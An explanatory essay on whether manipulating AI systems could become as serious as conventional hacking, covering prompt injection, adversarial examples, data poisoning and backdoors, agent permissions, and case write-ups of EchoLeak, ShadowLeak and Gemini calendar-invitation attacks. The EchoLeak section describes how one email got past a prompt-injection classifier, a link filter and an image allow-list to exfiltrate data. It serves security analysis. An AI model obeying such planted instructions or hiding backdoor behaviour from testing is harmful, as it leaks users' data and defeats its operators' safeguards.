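# Will manipulating AI systems become as serious a security threat as computer hacking?

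## How attacks on AI systems differ from attacks on computers

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make software that learned its behaviour from data serve the attacker's interests. Many such attacks involve no break-in. Someone who wants a company's email assistant to forward confidential messages may only need to send the company an email that the assistant will read, without having a password or finding a flaw in the mail server. Researchers had already shown by 2004 that crafted messages could get past machine-learning spam filters, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Such attacks can now do more harm because companies connect AI models to mailboxes, payment systems, source code and machinery. Whether they could rival computer hacking depends on how much power people give these systems and whether the attacks keep working.

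A *learned system* is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can send mail, run commands or make payments as well as write. Its *authority* is everything it may read, change or start. *Manipulation* means making an AI system serve an attacker through what the system reads, sees or trains on, without breaking into the computer it runs on. *Conventional hacking* means gaining access to or control of a computer through software flaws, stolen credentials or misconfiguration.

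### A conventional break-in, from flaw to patch

SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, is a useful example because the flaw is simple and a complete fix exists. SQL is the language programs use to give orders to databases. Suppose a shop's website asks customers to type their surname, and its code pastes whatever they type into an SQL command that finds the orders under that name. This works for ordinary customers, but a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes the command itself. The database then carries out the altered command, which might list every customer's orders or delete them. On some servers the attacker can then gain *code execution*, the ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's computer.

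The 2023 attacks on MOVEit Transfer, a product that organisations use to exchange files, followed this path to the end. According to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in the product on 27 May. The group used the flaw to install a web shell, a small program on the server that runs commands sent over the internet. The shell let the attackers run operating system commands, copy files out and create administrator accounts named "Health Check Service". Such an account is a *foothold*, access that outlasts the first attack. A victim who rebuilt the web server but kept the old database would have kept the intruders' accounts too. Progress, the maker of MOVEit, issued patches for three critical flaws between 31 May and 15 June. The security firm Emsisoft counted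 2,769 affected organisations, as reported in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

A programmer patches such a flaw by replacing the lines that paste the visitor's words into the command, and the attack stops working on every server that installs the update. The standard replacement is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's words separately. The database settles what the command does before it fills in the blank, so it can treat the visitor's words only as a name to look up. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered parameterised queries since 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). Software makers therefore had a known way to prevent SQL injection nineteen years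 before Cl0p's campaign, and some still fail to use it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model is trained to continue text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To build an assistant, a developer writes instructions in plain language, and the application combines them with the user's request and any documents, emails or web pages the task requires. The model receives all of this as one sequence. *Prompt injection* is getting a model to follow instructions that an attacker has placed in that sequence.

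When a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, a candidate can add hidden text that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that comparing this attack, known as prompt injection, to SQL injection is misleading. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, so a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

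Developers use markers to label each passage in the sequence as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and training is supposed to make the model rank the passages accordingly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then took a conversation about gardening in which the model's own working notes registered as "reasoning" at 85 percent, and relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The notes still registered as reasoning at 85 percent and as user text at only 2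 percent, because their style overrode the label.

This also shows in models' behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that 2 percent succeeded where the probe showed the least confusion about the source of the planted text, and 70 percent where it showed the most. That is a correlation, but another of their tests gives stronger evidence of a cause. They took an attack whose planted text imitated the model's own reasoning and had a second model reword the text, keeping its argument but removing the imitated style. The attack's success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

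Could better training make the separation perfect? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal machinery. Part of their proof is a standard result about telling two sources apart. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal states and must guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

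$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two collections of states differ. It is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same states equally often, and 1 if they have no states in common. The ideal observer still guesses wrong once in a hundred times when TV is 0.98, and makes no errors only when TV is exactly 1.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because a word such as "should" has the same numerical form whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has altered each word's representation, Pant and colleagues assume overlap rather than prove it. The gardening experiment makes this assumption plausible for the models that Ye and colleagues tested. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is consistent with a model on which one attack in a million succeeds. It also does not cover systems in which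 a separate program, beyond the model's control, decides which actions to allow.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent even if it separates instructions from data perfectly and follows no outside instructions. An agent that pays invoices might obey only its user and still send the money to a fraudster who had changed the account number on the invoice.

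### No line to edit

A learned system's behaviour is determined by its parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. A programmer can find the faulty line of code behind a web form, but nobody can identify the few parameters that make a model obey a hidden line in a CV. The developer's main recourse is to train the model further on examples of the attack paired with the right response. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the view of a workshop of security and machine learning specialists that such retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work and is sometimes not feasible.

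Training against an attack also tends to fix the specific example but miss similar ones. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, note that a model may refuse a request in English but grant it in another language or encoding. They cite a stock phrase for overriding a developer's instructions that worked against OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. A request can be worded in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them. Pant and colleagues also incorporate this point into their proof.

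Developers can patch the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters and permissions. Weaknesses in the model itself have no clean repair, but Musser and colleagues observe that some flaws in AI systems are short-lived, because owners who keep retraining a model on new data also change its weaknesses. An attacker's trick can therefore stop working without anyone having discovered it.

### Five routes to manipulation

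The oldest kind of attack is the *adversarial example*, an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) demonstrates this with a photograph of Healy Hall at Georgetown University, which a common image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes that a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that the technique also works outdoors, using a small sticker on the road that could make a Tesla veer.

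Attacks vary in how much the attacker must know. Someone with full knowledge of a model (a *white-box* attack) can directly calculate the necessary changes to an input. Someone with none (a *black-box* attack) can submit trial inputs and watch the answers, or work out the changes on a substitute model and then use them on the target. NIST reports that recent trial-input methods typically need fewer than 1,000 inputs. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST wants researchers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have a history of publishing defences that held only against weak ones.

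The crafted input to a language model can simply be an instruction. In *direct* prompt injection, the user is the attacker. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, who becomes the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single planted web page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its training taught it to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but one can occur without the other. Planted text that asks an email assistant to forward a message needs no jailbreak, because forwarding messages is part of the assistant's job.

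A working SQL injection does the same thing each time, while a language model can respond differently to the same input. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that get the attacker's intended result or the share of targets for which the attacker gets it within a stated number of attempts. The two can differ greatly. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt will succeed against about 63 percent of targets when the attacker can try a hundred times on each.

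*Data poisoning* means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, and an attacker can sometimes buy web domains that appear on a published list of training sources and replace the pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training the larger models on twenty times as much clean data did not protect them. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and further training on clean data weakened it somewhat.

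Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results for poisoned models that turn requests into computer commands. On a standard set of requests without the trigger, the finished models produced the attacker's command 0.0 percent of the time, and they did their normal work as well as clean models did. The drawback for the attacker is that someone must later get the trigger into the model's input.

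An attacker who can tamper with a model before delivery does not need a developer to collect poisoned web pages. Many organisations build on models that others trained, and NIST cites research in which backdoors survived further training by the customer. NIST's catalogue also includes attacks that copy a model or extract its training data. These attacks steal from an AI system without influencing its behaviour, so they are not manipulation, although a stolen copy makes white-box attacks possible.

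| Route | What the attacker can touch | What they must know | Who suffers | What they can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted input at the time of use | What the system sees or hears: an image, a road surface, a file | Anything from the answers to a few hundred trial inputs up to the whole model | The system's owner and anyone who relies on its judgement | An error of their choosing, such as malware that passes a filter |
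| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, email, document or invitation that a model will read | That an assistant is likely to read it, and roughly which tools it has | Usually the assistant's own user | Whatever the assistant's authority covers: data, messages, payments, sometimes code execution |
| The user as attacker | Their own conversation with the model | Very little beyond how to use the product | The operator, or third parties whom the output helps to harm | Forbidden output, confidential instructions, misuse of the operator's tools |
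| Data poisoning | Part of the material that a developer will train on | Where the developer collects data; not the model's internals | Anyone who uses the model on the chosen subject or meets the trigger | Wrong answers on that subject, or a backdoor |
| Tampering before delivery | The model's parameters or training code | The model, and something about its future use | Organisations that build on the model, and their customers | A backdoor that may survive the customer's own training |

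### The confused deputy

Several gains in the table depend on what the misdirected system is authorized to do. Security engineers called this the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

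The code that produced the output was correct when its programmer wrote it, but the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one applied to which file. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf.

An agent that reads email is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to its owner's files, so a stranger who has no such access can in effect gain it by sending a message that steers the agent. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. Brodt and colleagues contrast prompt injection with SQL injection, whose damage they describe as mostly confined to the database. They seem to overstate the contrast, since in the MOVEit attack Cl0p went from a database flaw to running commands on the server. But they are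 right that a prompt injection can reach further with every permission and tool the application receives.

Hardy's preferred solution was for the user to give the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name. The capability identifies a file and carries the user's permission to write to it, so the compiler never uses its own authority to fulfil a user's request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no comparable internal fix, and recommends limiting the likelihood and damage of attacks instead.

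### Manipulating AI and hacking with AI

The phrase "AI attack" can also mean that a criminal used a model to write malware, find software flaws or compose fraudulent emails. The AI system is then a tool, and the target is an ordinary computer or person. A break-in of that kind is conventional hacking, even if the model made it much faster. In manipulation, the AI system is the target, and the attacker may use no AI at all, as when the job candidate added the hidden line with a word processor.

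A single crime can involve both manipulation and hacking. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with malware has manipulated an AI system, but the intrusion that follows is hacking. Manipulation can also be how the attacker gets in, as the SQL flaw was at MOVEit, when planted text leads a coding agent to execute the attacker's commands. Anyone who ignores this distinction when counting attacks will blame manipulation for damage that unpatched servers and stolen passwords made possible.

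### Four meanings of "consequential"

Manipulating AI systems could be as serious a threat as hacking by one measure and much less serious by another. One measure is *total losses*, which combines the money stolen, the cost of repairs and the losses from interrupted business over some period. A few ruinous attacks can produce the same total as many small ones.

*Frequency* is the number of attacks or victims, regardless of the damage. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, according to NIST. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Attacks on AI systems are also harder to count than computer break-ins because they can resemble ordinary use. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether or not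 the wearer intends it.

The *worst single event* depends on how much one attack can reach. The MOVEit hack reached so far because thousands of organisations ran the same product, which had a flaw. Manipulation would need something similar, such as many agents built on the same model or reading the same poisoned source, or one agent with authority over something very large. A kind of attack can matter in this sense even if it is rare and does little damage on average.

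An attack's *strategic value to states* may never show up in loss statistics. Lohn imagines a military supplier whose ordering system learns from poisoned data to halve the oil it sends to Syria in any month after more than 10,000 screws have gone to Kazakhstan. An adversary who can arrange the screw shipments can then cause an oil shortage when it chooses. Lohn doubted that such operations would often be worth their cost to the United States. The specialists whom Musser and colleagues gathered expected attacks wherever criminals could see a clear profit or states could see an advantage. A state may need an attack to work only once, at the right time, while a criminal business wants one that keeps working.

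## The argument and the doubts about whether attacks can last

The argument that manipulating AI systems could come to matter as much as hacking computers has four premises:

1. People give learned systems growing authority over data, money, software and machinery.
2. Whoever steers such a system gains the use of its authority.
3. Steering one stays affordable for criminals or states.
4. Attackers can repeat or sustain the steering long enough to do great harm.

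If only the first three hold, there will be some theft and sabotage, as with any new technology that handles money. For AI manipulation to rival hacking, attackers must also keep succeeding after defenders respond, and most of the serious doubts are about whether they can.

### How the argument developed

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in a 2016 essay on security and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. According to the summary in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he held that every alignment problem is also a security problem and vice versa, partly because a system in the real world must stay stable when adversaries attack its code, hardware or rewards. He also expected that an adversary would probably cause any serious failure before it happened by itself. This is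 a reason to expect attacks on powerful systems, but it leaves open how long any one attack would keep working.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's 2019 policy report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that armies, police forces and companies were adopting learned systems for critical work, and that the weakness lay in how these systems learn, so programmers could not patch it like an ordinary bug. Comiter expected attacks to become easy, as deepfakes had. Deepfakes came from advanced research, but amateurs made them in large numbers once someone had packaged the method in an app. He also worried about "monocultures", in which many organisations use one supplier's model and a single successful attack works on all of them.

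In his opening example, he wrote that an attacker could use about $1.50 worth of tape to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, and that tape at the busiest junctions could paralyse a city's transport. A year later, Lohn was less alarmed by a similar attack. A car may also use other evidence, such as the usual presence of stop signs at junctions, laser detection of crossing traffic and the fact that other cars are stopping. An attacker who fools its camera then controls only one source of evidence among several. The second premise therefore needs qualifying, because steering a model gives an attacker only as much power as the rest of the system lets the model use.

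But Lohn agreed with Comiter on cost and repair. The attack that made the model classify Healy Hall as a triceratops needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second, although he had an exact copy of the model to work on. He judged that finding a new attack generally costs less than retraining a model, and compared the contest between attackers and defenders to Whack-a-Mole.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, gives subjective estimates of whether and when adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) will be solved. The researchers gave a 20 percent chance of a solution before transformative AI, meaning AI on which a large part of the world economy would depend. They gave a 45 percent chance of a solution afterwards and a 35 percent chance of no solution ever. On these figures, there is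 an 80 percent chance that the world will come to depend on AI systems while attackers can still exploit them. The researchers mainly feared that a powerful AI system would exploit the weaker ones supervising its training, but their forecast also applies to human attackers.

They also set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Under this definition, attackers could permanently trick the systems into giving them 10 percent more in a trade. They could also divert most of a system's resources for a time, provided that the harm was not permanent and that they eventually ran out of such exploits. A world that met this standard could still have a great deal of crime. But the definition is useful here because the fourth premise also depends on whether attackers run out of exploits.

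### What people let agents do

By late 2026 many organisations had given agents the power to act. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents. Agents may make or approve material business decisions in 41 percent of these organisations, start financial transactions in 21 percent, and sign and execute contracts in 19 percent. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70 percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems that a business runs on, with nobody checking its work.

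Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools in its customers' organisations, found that many agents run on their creator's credentials and so have the same access (Help Net Security, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, 2026). If a sales manager builds such an agent inside the company's customer database, it can reach whatever the manager can. An attacker who steers the agent gains that access too, and the logs will record the agent's actions under the manager's name.

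Programmers have also delegated a lot. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask the user's permission for each action by default, but users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code to default to auto mode in five days* (2026, in Chinese). In August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the agent would work without step-by-step approval unless the user chose otherwise. A classifier now checks its actions instead.

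PYMNTS's *Agentic Edge Index* (2026) found more caution, with 89 percent of large US companies using agents but only 20 percent willing to let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. This is hard to reconcile with EY's results. The gap may come partly from the samples, since EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, and partly from differences in the questions. Many of these surveys also come from companies that sell security products or advice, and the respondents were describing their own organisations.

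Records of what agents do are better evidence than opinions about them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering. The data cover one company's models, end in early 2026 and rely on a Claude model's classifications, but they suggest that most delegated work was still low-risk.

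Shopping is further behind. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said purchases by agents were in their early days and volumes were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. The first premise therefore has good support in software and office work, but much less so far in consumer payments.

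### An illustrative calculation

The expected harm from one hole is roughly the number of agents an attacker reaches each day, times the success rate, times the harm per success, times the days until the hole closes:

$$H = N \times p \times h \times d$$

As an illustration, suppose an attacker's planted email reaches 10,000 agents a day, 1 percent of them obey it, and each success costs the victim $500. If the developer takes ten days to fix the vulnerability, the expected harm is $500,000.

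| Illustrative case | Agents reached per day | Success rate | Harm per success | Days open | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 1% | $500 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Developer closes the hole in a day | 10,000 | 1% | $500 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Agents have a hundred times the authority | 10,000 | 1% | $50,000 | 10 | $50 million |
| A hundred times the authority, closed in a day | 10,000 | 1% | $50,000 | 1 | $5 million |
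| Closed in a day, but a new hole every week for a year | 10,000 | 1% | $500 | 52 | $2.6 million |

Fixing the hole in one day instead of ten removes nine-tenths of the harm. But if harm grows in proportion to an agent's authority, a hundredfold increase in authority more than cancels that gain. The developer would then have to close the hole in under two and a half hours to keep the loss at $500,000. Owners can also limit the harm from each successful attack. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday. A $200 cap would reduce the loss in the starting case to $200,000, even if the developer still took ten days.

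In the last row of the table, every hole closes within a day, but the year's losses are still five times those of the starting case. This is why it matters whether attackers run out of exploits. Whether an attacker would carry on after one hole closes depends on how much work it takes to find the next one. If the attacker keeps a tenth of what victims lose, each one-day hole brings in $5,000. That is enough to justify spending an afternoon on finding a new wording, but not a month of a skilled team's time.

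The formula treats the four numbers as independent, but they aren't. Large thefts attract attention, so a vulnerability that costs victims $5 million a day would probably not stay open for ten days. But the damage can continue after the vulnerability is fixed if the attacker still has access. An average is also a poor guide to the worst single event.

### Cautious owners and reversible mistakes

Most objections to the argument are that one of these numbers will stay small. Perhaps owners will never leave an exploitable system in charge of anything valuable. Comiter wanted owners to be this careful and proposed "AI suitability tests", in which an organisation weighs a system's vulnerability, the consequences of an attack and the alternatives, and may decide not to use AI at all. Many shoppers are already this careful. Only 37 percent of North American consumers are ready to let AI act for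 them, even on routine tasks, according to a report from the identity company Okta described in Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026).

Businesses have been less careful, perhaps because they see the savings from an agent every week and may never have seen an attack on one. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, Help Net Security found that 62 percent agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio told the outlet that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Similarly, software makers kept shipping SQL injection flaws for many years after they had a complete fix. The objection would be right if owners responded to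 a costly and public attack by permanently cutting their agents' permissions, but wrong if they added a filter and restored the permissions a few months later.

A related hope is that people will notice failures and reverse them. Banks can cancel some payments, and programmers can restore an earlier version of their code. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations in EY's survey reported that they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. If only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, most mistakes should be fixable.

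But 0.8 percent of a million actions is 8,000, and an attacker would look for those. Once a thief has read a confidential file, the disclosure can't be undone. Even a reversible action does lasting harm if nobody notices it, and organisations often notice late. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), fewer than one in five detected their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening, and many took a day or longer. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* (2026) reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals in which only 12.5 percent said they could consistently trace everything an agent had done.

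People are also poor at catching bad actions in advance. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, according to ITmedia's *Why Claude Code made "auto mode" the default* (2026, in Japanese). Those who had already answered more than 50 requests stopped it about 5 percent of the time.

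The same experiment somewhat supports the objection, because the automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands. In a separate test, the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's gaps. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on attacks the company had not seen fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. So automatic checks may make the objection stronger than the record of human supervision suggests. Judging the objection would require data from real incidents on how long victims took to discover a manipulation and how much of the loss they recovered.

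### Footholds and easier crimes

A conventional intruder can keep access to a system after breaking in. Cl0p's administrator accounts, for example, would have survived a partial clean-up of the victims' servers. An agent that obeys a planted email, however, does so in one session. When the session ends, the model's parameters are unchanged and the attacker may have nothing left. On this view, an attacker who relies on manipulation must start again each time.

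An attacker who wants a single large payment needs only one session. A manipulated agent with enough authority can also create a lasting foothold, for instance by opening an account or changing a program that will run again the next day. Material planted on a web page can keep reaching new agents until someone removes it. Careless management also helps attacks last. In the survey behind Help Net Security's figures on detection, 42 percent of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Useful evidence would show how long attackers' influence has lasted after the first session, and whether victims could end it by closing the session or had to rebuild something.

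Criminals may also have no reason to manipulate AI systems while easier crimes exist. Help Net Security describes the 2025 breach at Salesloft Drift, whose customers had given its AI chat tool tokens, digital keys that let it work inside their Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. The tool was valuable to them because of its authority, which fits the first premise, but they gained that authority through ordinary theft and did not need to manipulate the model. FAR.AI's researchers conceded in 2023 that, for the most part, people were not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities.

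This objection is strong for the present but weaker as a forecast. Criminals choose the methods that take the least money and effort, and Comiter's comparison with deepfakes shows how quickly a packaged tool can lower the skill a crime requires. Manipulation also becomes relatively more attractive when a company protects its passwords and tokens well. Evidence against the objection would include cases in which criminals had a conventional way in but manipulated an agent instead, or paid for ready-made tools to do so.

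### Repairs and better models

Developers do close holes, and a published attack may stop working within days. Cryptography offers a hopeful precedent. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, including the Data Encryption Standard, which was introduced in 1975 and broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny ever since. FAR.AI's researchers use this history to argue that defenders can gain a permanent advantage if there are solutions that are hard to find but extremely hard to break. They also expect funding for this work to grow enormously once large parts of the economy depend on AI.

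Machine learning had not followed that path when they wrote, and they knew of no learned system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. With one of the best defences for image classifiers in 2022, 77.8 percent of answers on a standard test were correct and provably unchanged by any alteration below a certain tiny size. For alterations three times as large, still invisible to a person, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. By comparison, a well-known classifier had scored 62 percent on unaltered pictures in 2012. The defence also made classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, at 84 percent against 91 percent for the best undefended model, so a developer who installed it would have sold a worse product.

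A permanent fix inside the model is less likely than it was in cryptography, because a cipher has one narrow, exactly defined job, while an assistant must respond sensibly to anything people write. But attacks can become unprofitable without a permanent fix. That depends on how much each repair raises the cost of the next successful attack. If every repair makes the next attack ten times as expensive, attackers will run out of exploits they can afford. If the cost hardly changes, as with the Go programs that researchers beat, repaired and beat again, fast patching only keeps each loss small.

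Better models might resist manipulation without special fixes. Some present weaknesses come from incompetence, and a system that understands its task may be harder to mislead. FAR.AI's researchers accepted that greater capability often improves robustness, but doubted that it would be enough, since intelligent people also fall for manipulation, and some cult members have given up their possessions, liberty and even lives. Attackers will have better models too. The researchers would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but thought it very plausible that they would fall to newer ones.

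Another difficulty is that people give more authority to systems they trust. In EY's survey, some organisations could monitor most of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Of these, 54 percent trusted agents to make financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and it concerns controls around the agents more than the models, but people could easily give agents more authority as models improve, too. In the illustrative calculation, if the success rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while authority grows a hundredfold, expected harm rises from $500,000 to $5 million.

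FAR.AI's researchers proposed comparing the growth of robustness with the growth of capability as models get larger. If robustness grows more slowly, the gap between them widens with each generation. An equivalent test for language models would be to give attackers the same budget against each successive model, let them adapt to its defences, and record how often they succeed. The argument would no longer hold if that success rate fell faster than the authority given to agents built on the models rose.

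## Office and home assistants taken over by an email or an invitation

One premise of the argument is that whoever steers an AI system can use its authority. Assistants that handle email, calendars and web browsing are a good test of this, because they have wide access to private information and routinely read text from strangers. Security researchers have taken over several of the best-known ones since 2025. In some demonstrations they obtained only a few meeting titles, and in one they gained control of the whole computer.

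### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adding the passages it finds to the model's input. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security exploited this to build EchoLeak, an attack that could steal company data with one email.

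Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked. The email covered many workplace topics, so Copilot would probably retrieve part of it whatever the employee asked about. It instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and write it into the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image and so sent the information to the researchers' server. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

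The attack had to get past four safeguards. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to spot planted instructions, but the researchers had worded theirs as advice to a human reader. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them. The browser's content security policy allowed images only from an approved list of websites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere. Copilot also normally names the emails it draws on, but the planted text told it not to name this one. The link filter and the approved list are ordinary web protections that programmers can repair like any other software, so EchoLeak was partly a conventional exploit, built around a prompt injection.

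The attackers needed this indirect route because Copilot could not send emails on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). They could steal whatever was in the model's input, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* adds that Copilot shows each employee only the data that employee may see. An intruder who could run code on the employee's computer could usually read much of the same material. That intruder could also change or delete files, record passwords, install a program that survives a restart and try to reach other machines on the network, none of which EchoLeak allowed. EchoLeak's one advantage over a simple file-stealing program was that the model found the valuable parts for the attacker.

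Security specialists rate flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"), according to GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws. Both rated the threat to confidentiality "high" and the threat to the system's availability "none". Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and include some tampering with data. Reddy and Gujral concluded that prompt injection had become comparable in severity to conventional attacks. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they rate what an attacker could do with a flaw and don't measure harm that anyone suffered.

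No victims are known. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before it affected customers, and CISA recorded no exploitation. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an employee would have noticed at most a broken image. A related attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, called ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a victim to detect. A planted email made the research agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own computer and company network might hold no trace of it. Researchers found this flaw too, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

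### Calendar invitations to Gemini

Copilot could read a lot but do little, while Google's Gemini assistants could also change calendars, open apps and operate household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what an attacker could do with those powers by hiding instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini retrieved the title and the instructions became part of the conversation. In many of the tests, Gemini carried out the harmful action when the user next said something like "thanks".

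The attacker needed only the victim's email address, with no special equipment or access to the model. The invitation also had to appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users hide invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expected most people to keep the default setting. They pointed out that a jealous partner or a colleague would already be a known sender.

The study rates 14 scenarios for risk:

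| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening the windows at home; stealing emails; a message that spreads itself to the victim's contacts |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing for passwords or card numbers |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; switching lights on or off; finding the user's approximate location |
| Medium | Advertising; deleting or adding calendar events; starting a file download |
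| Low | Disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory |

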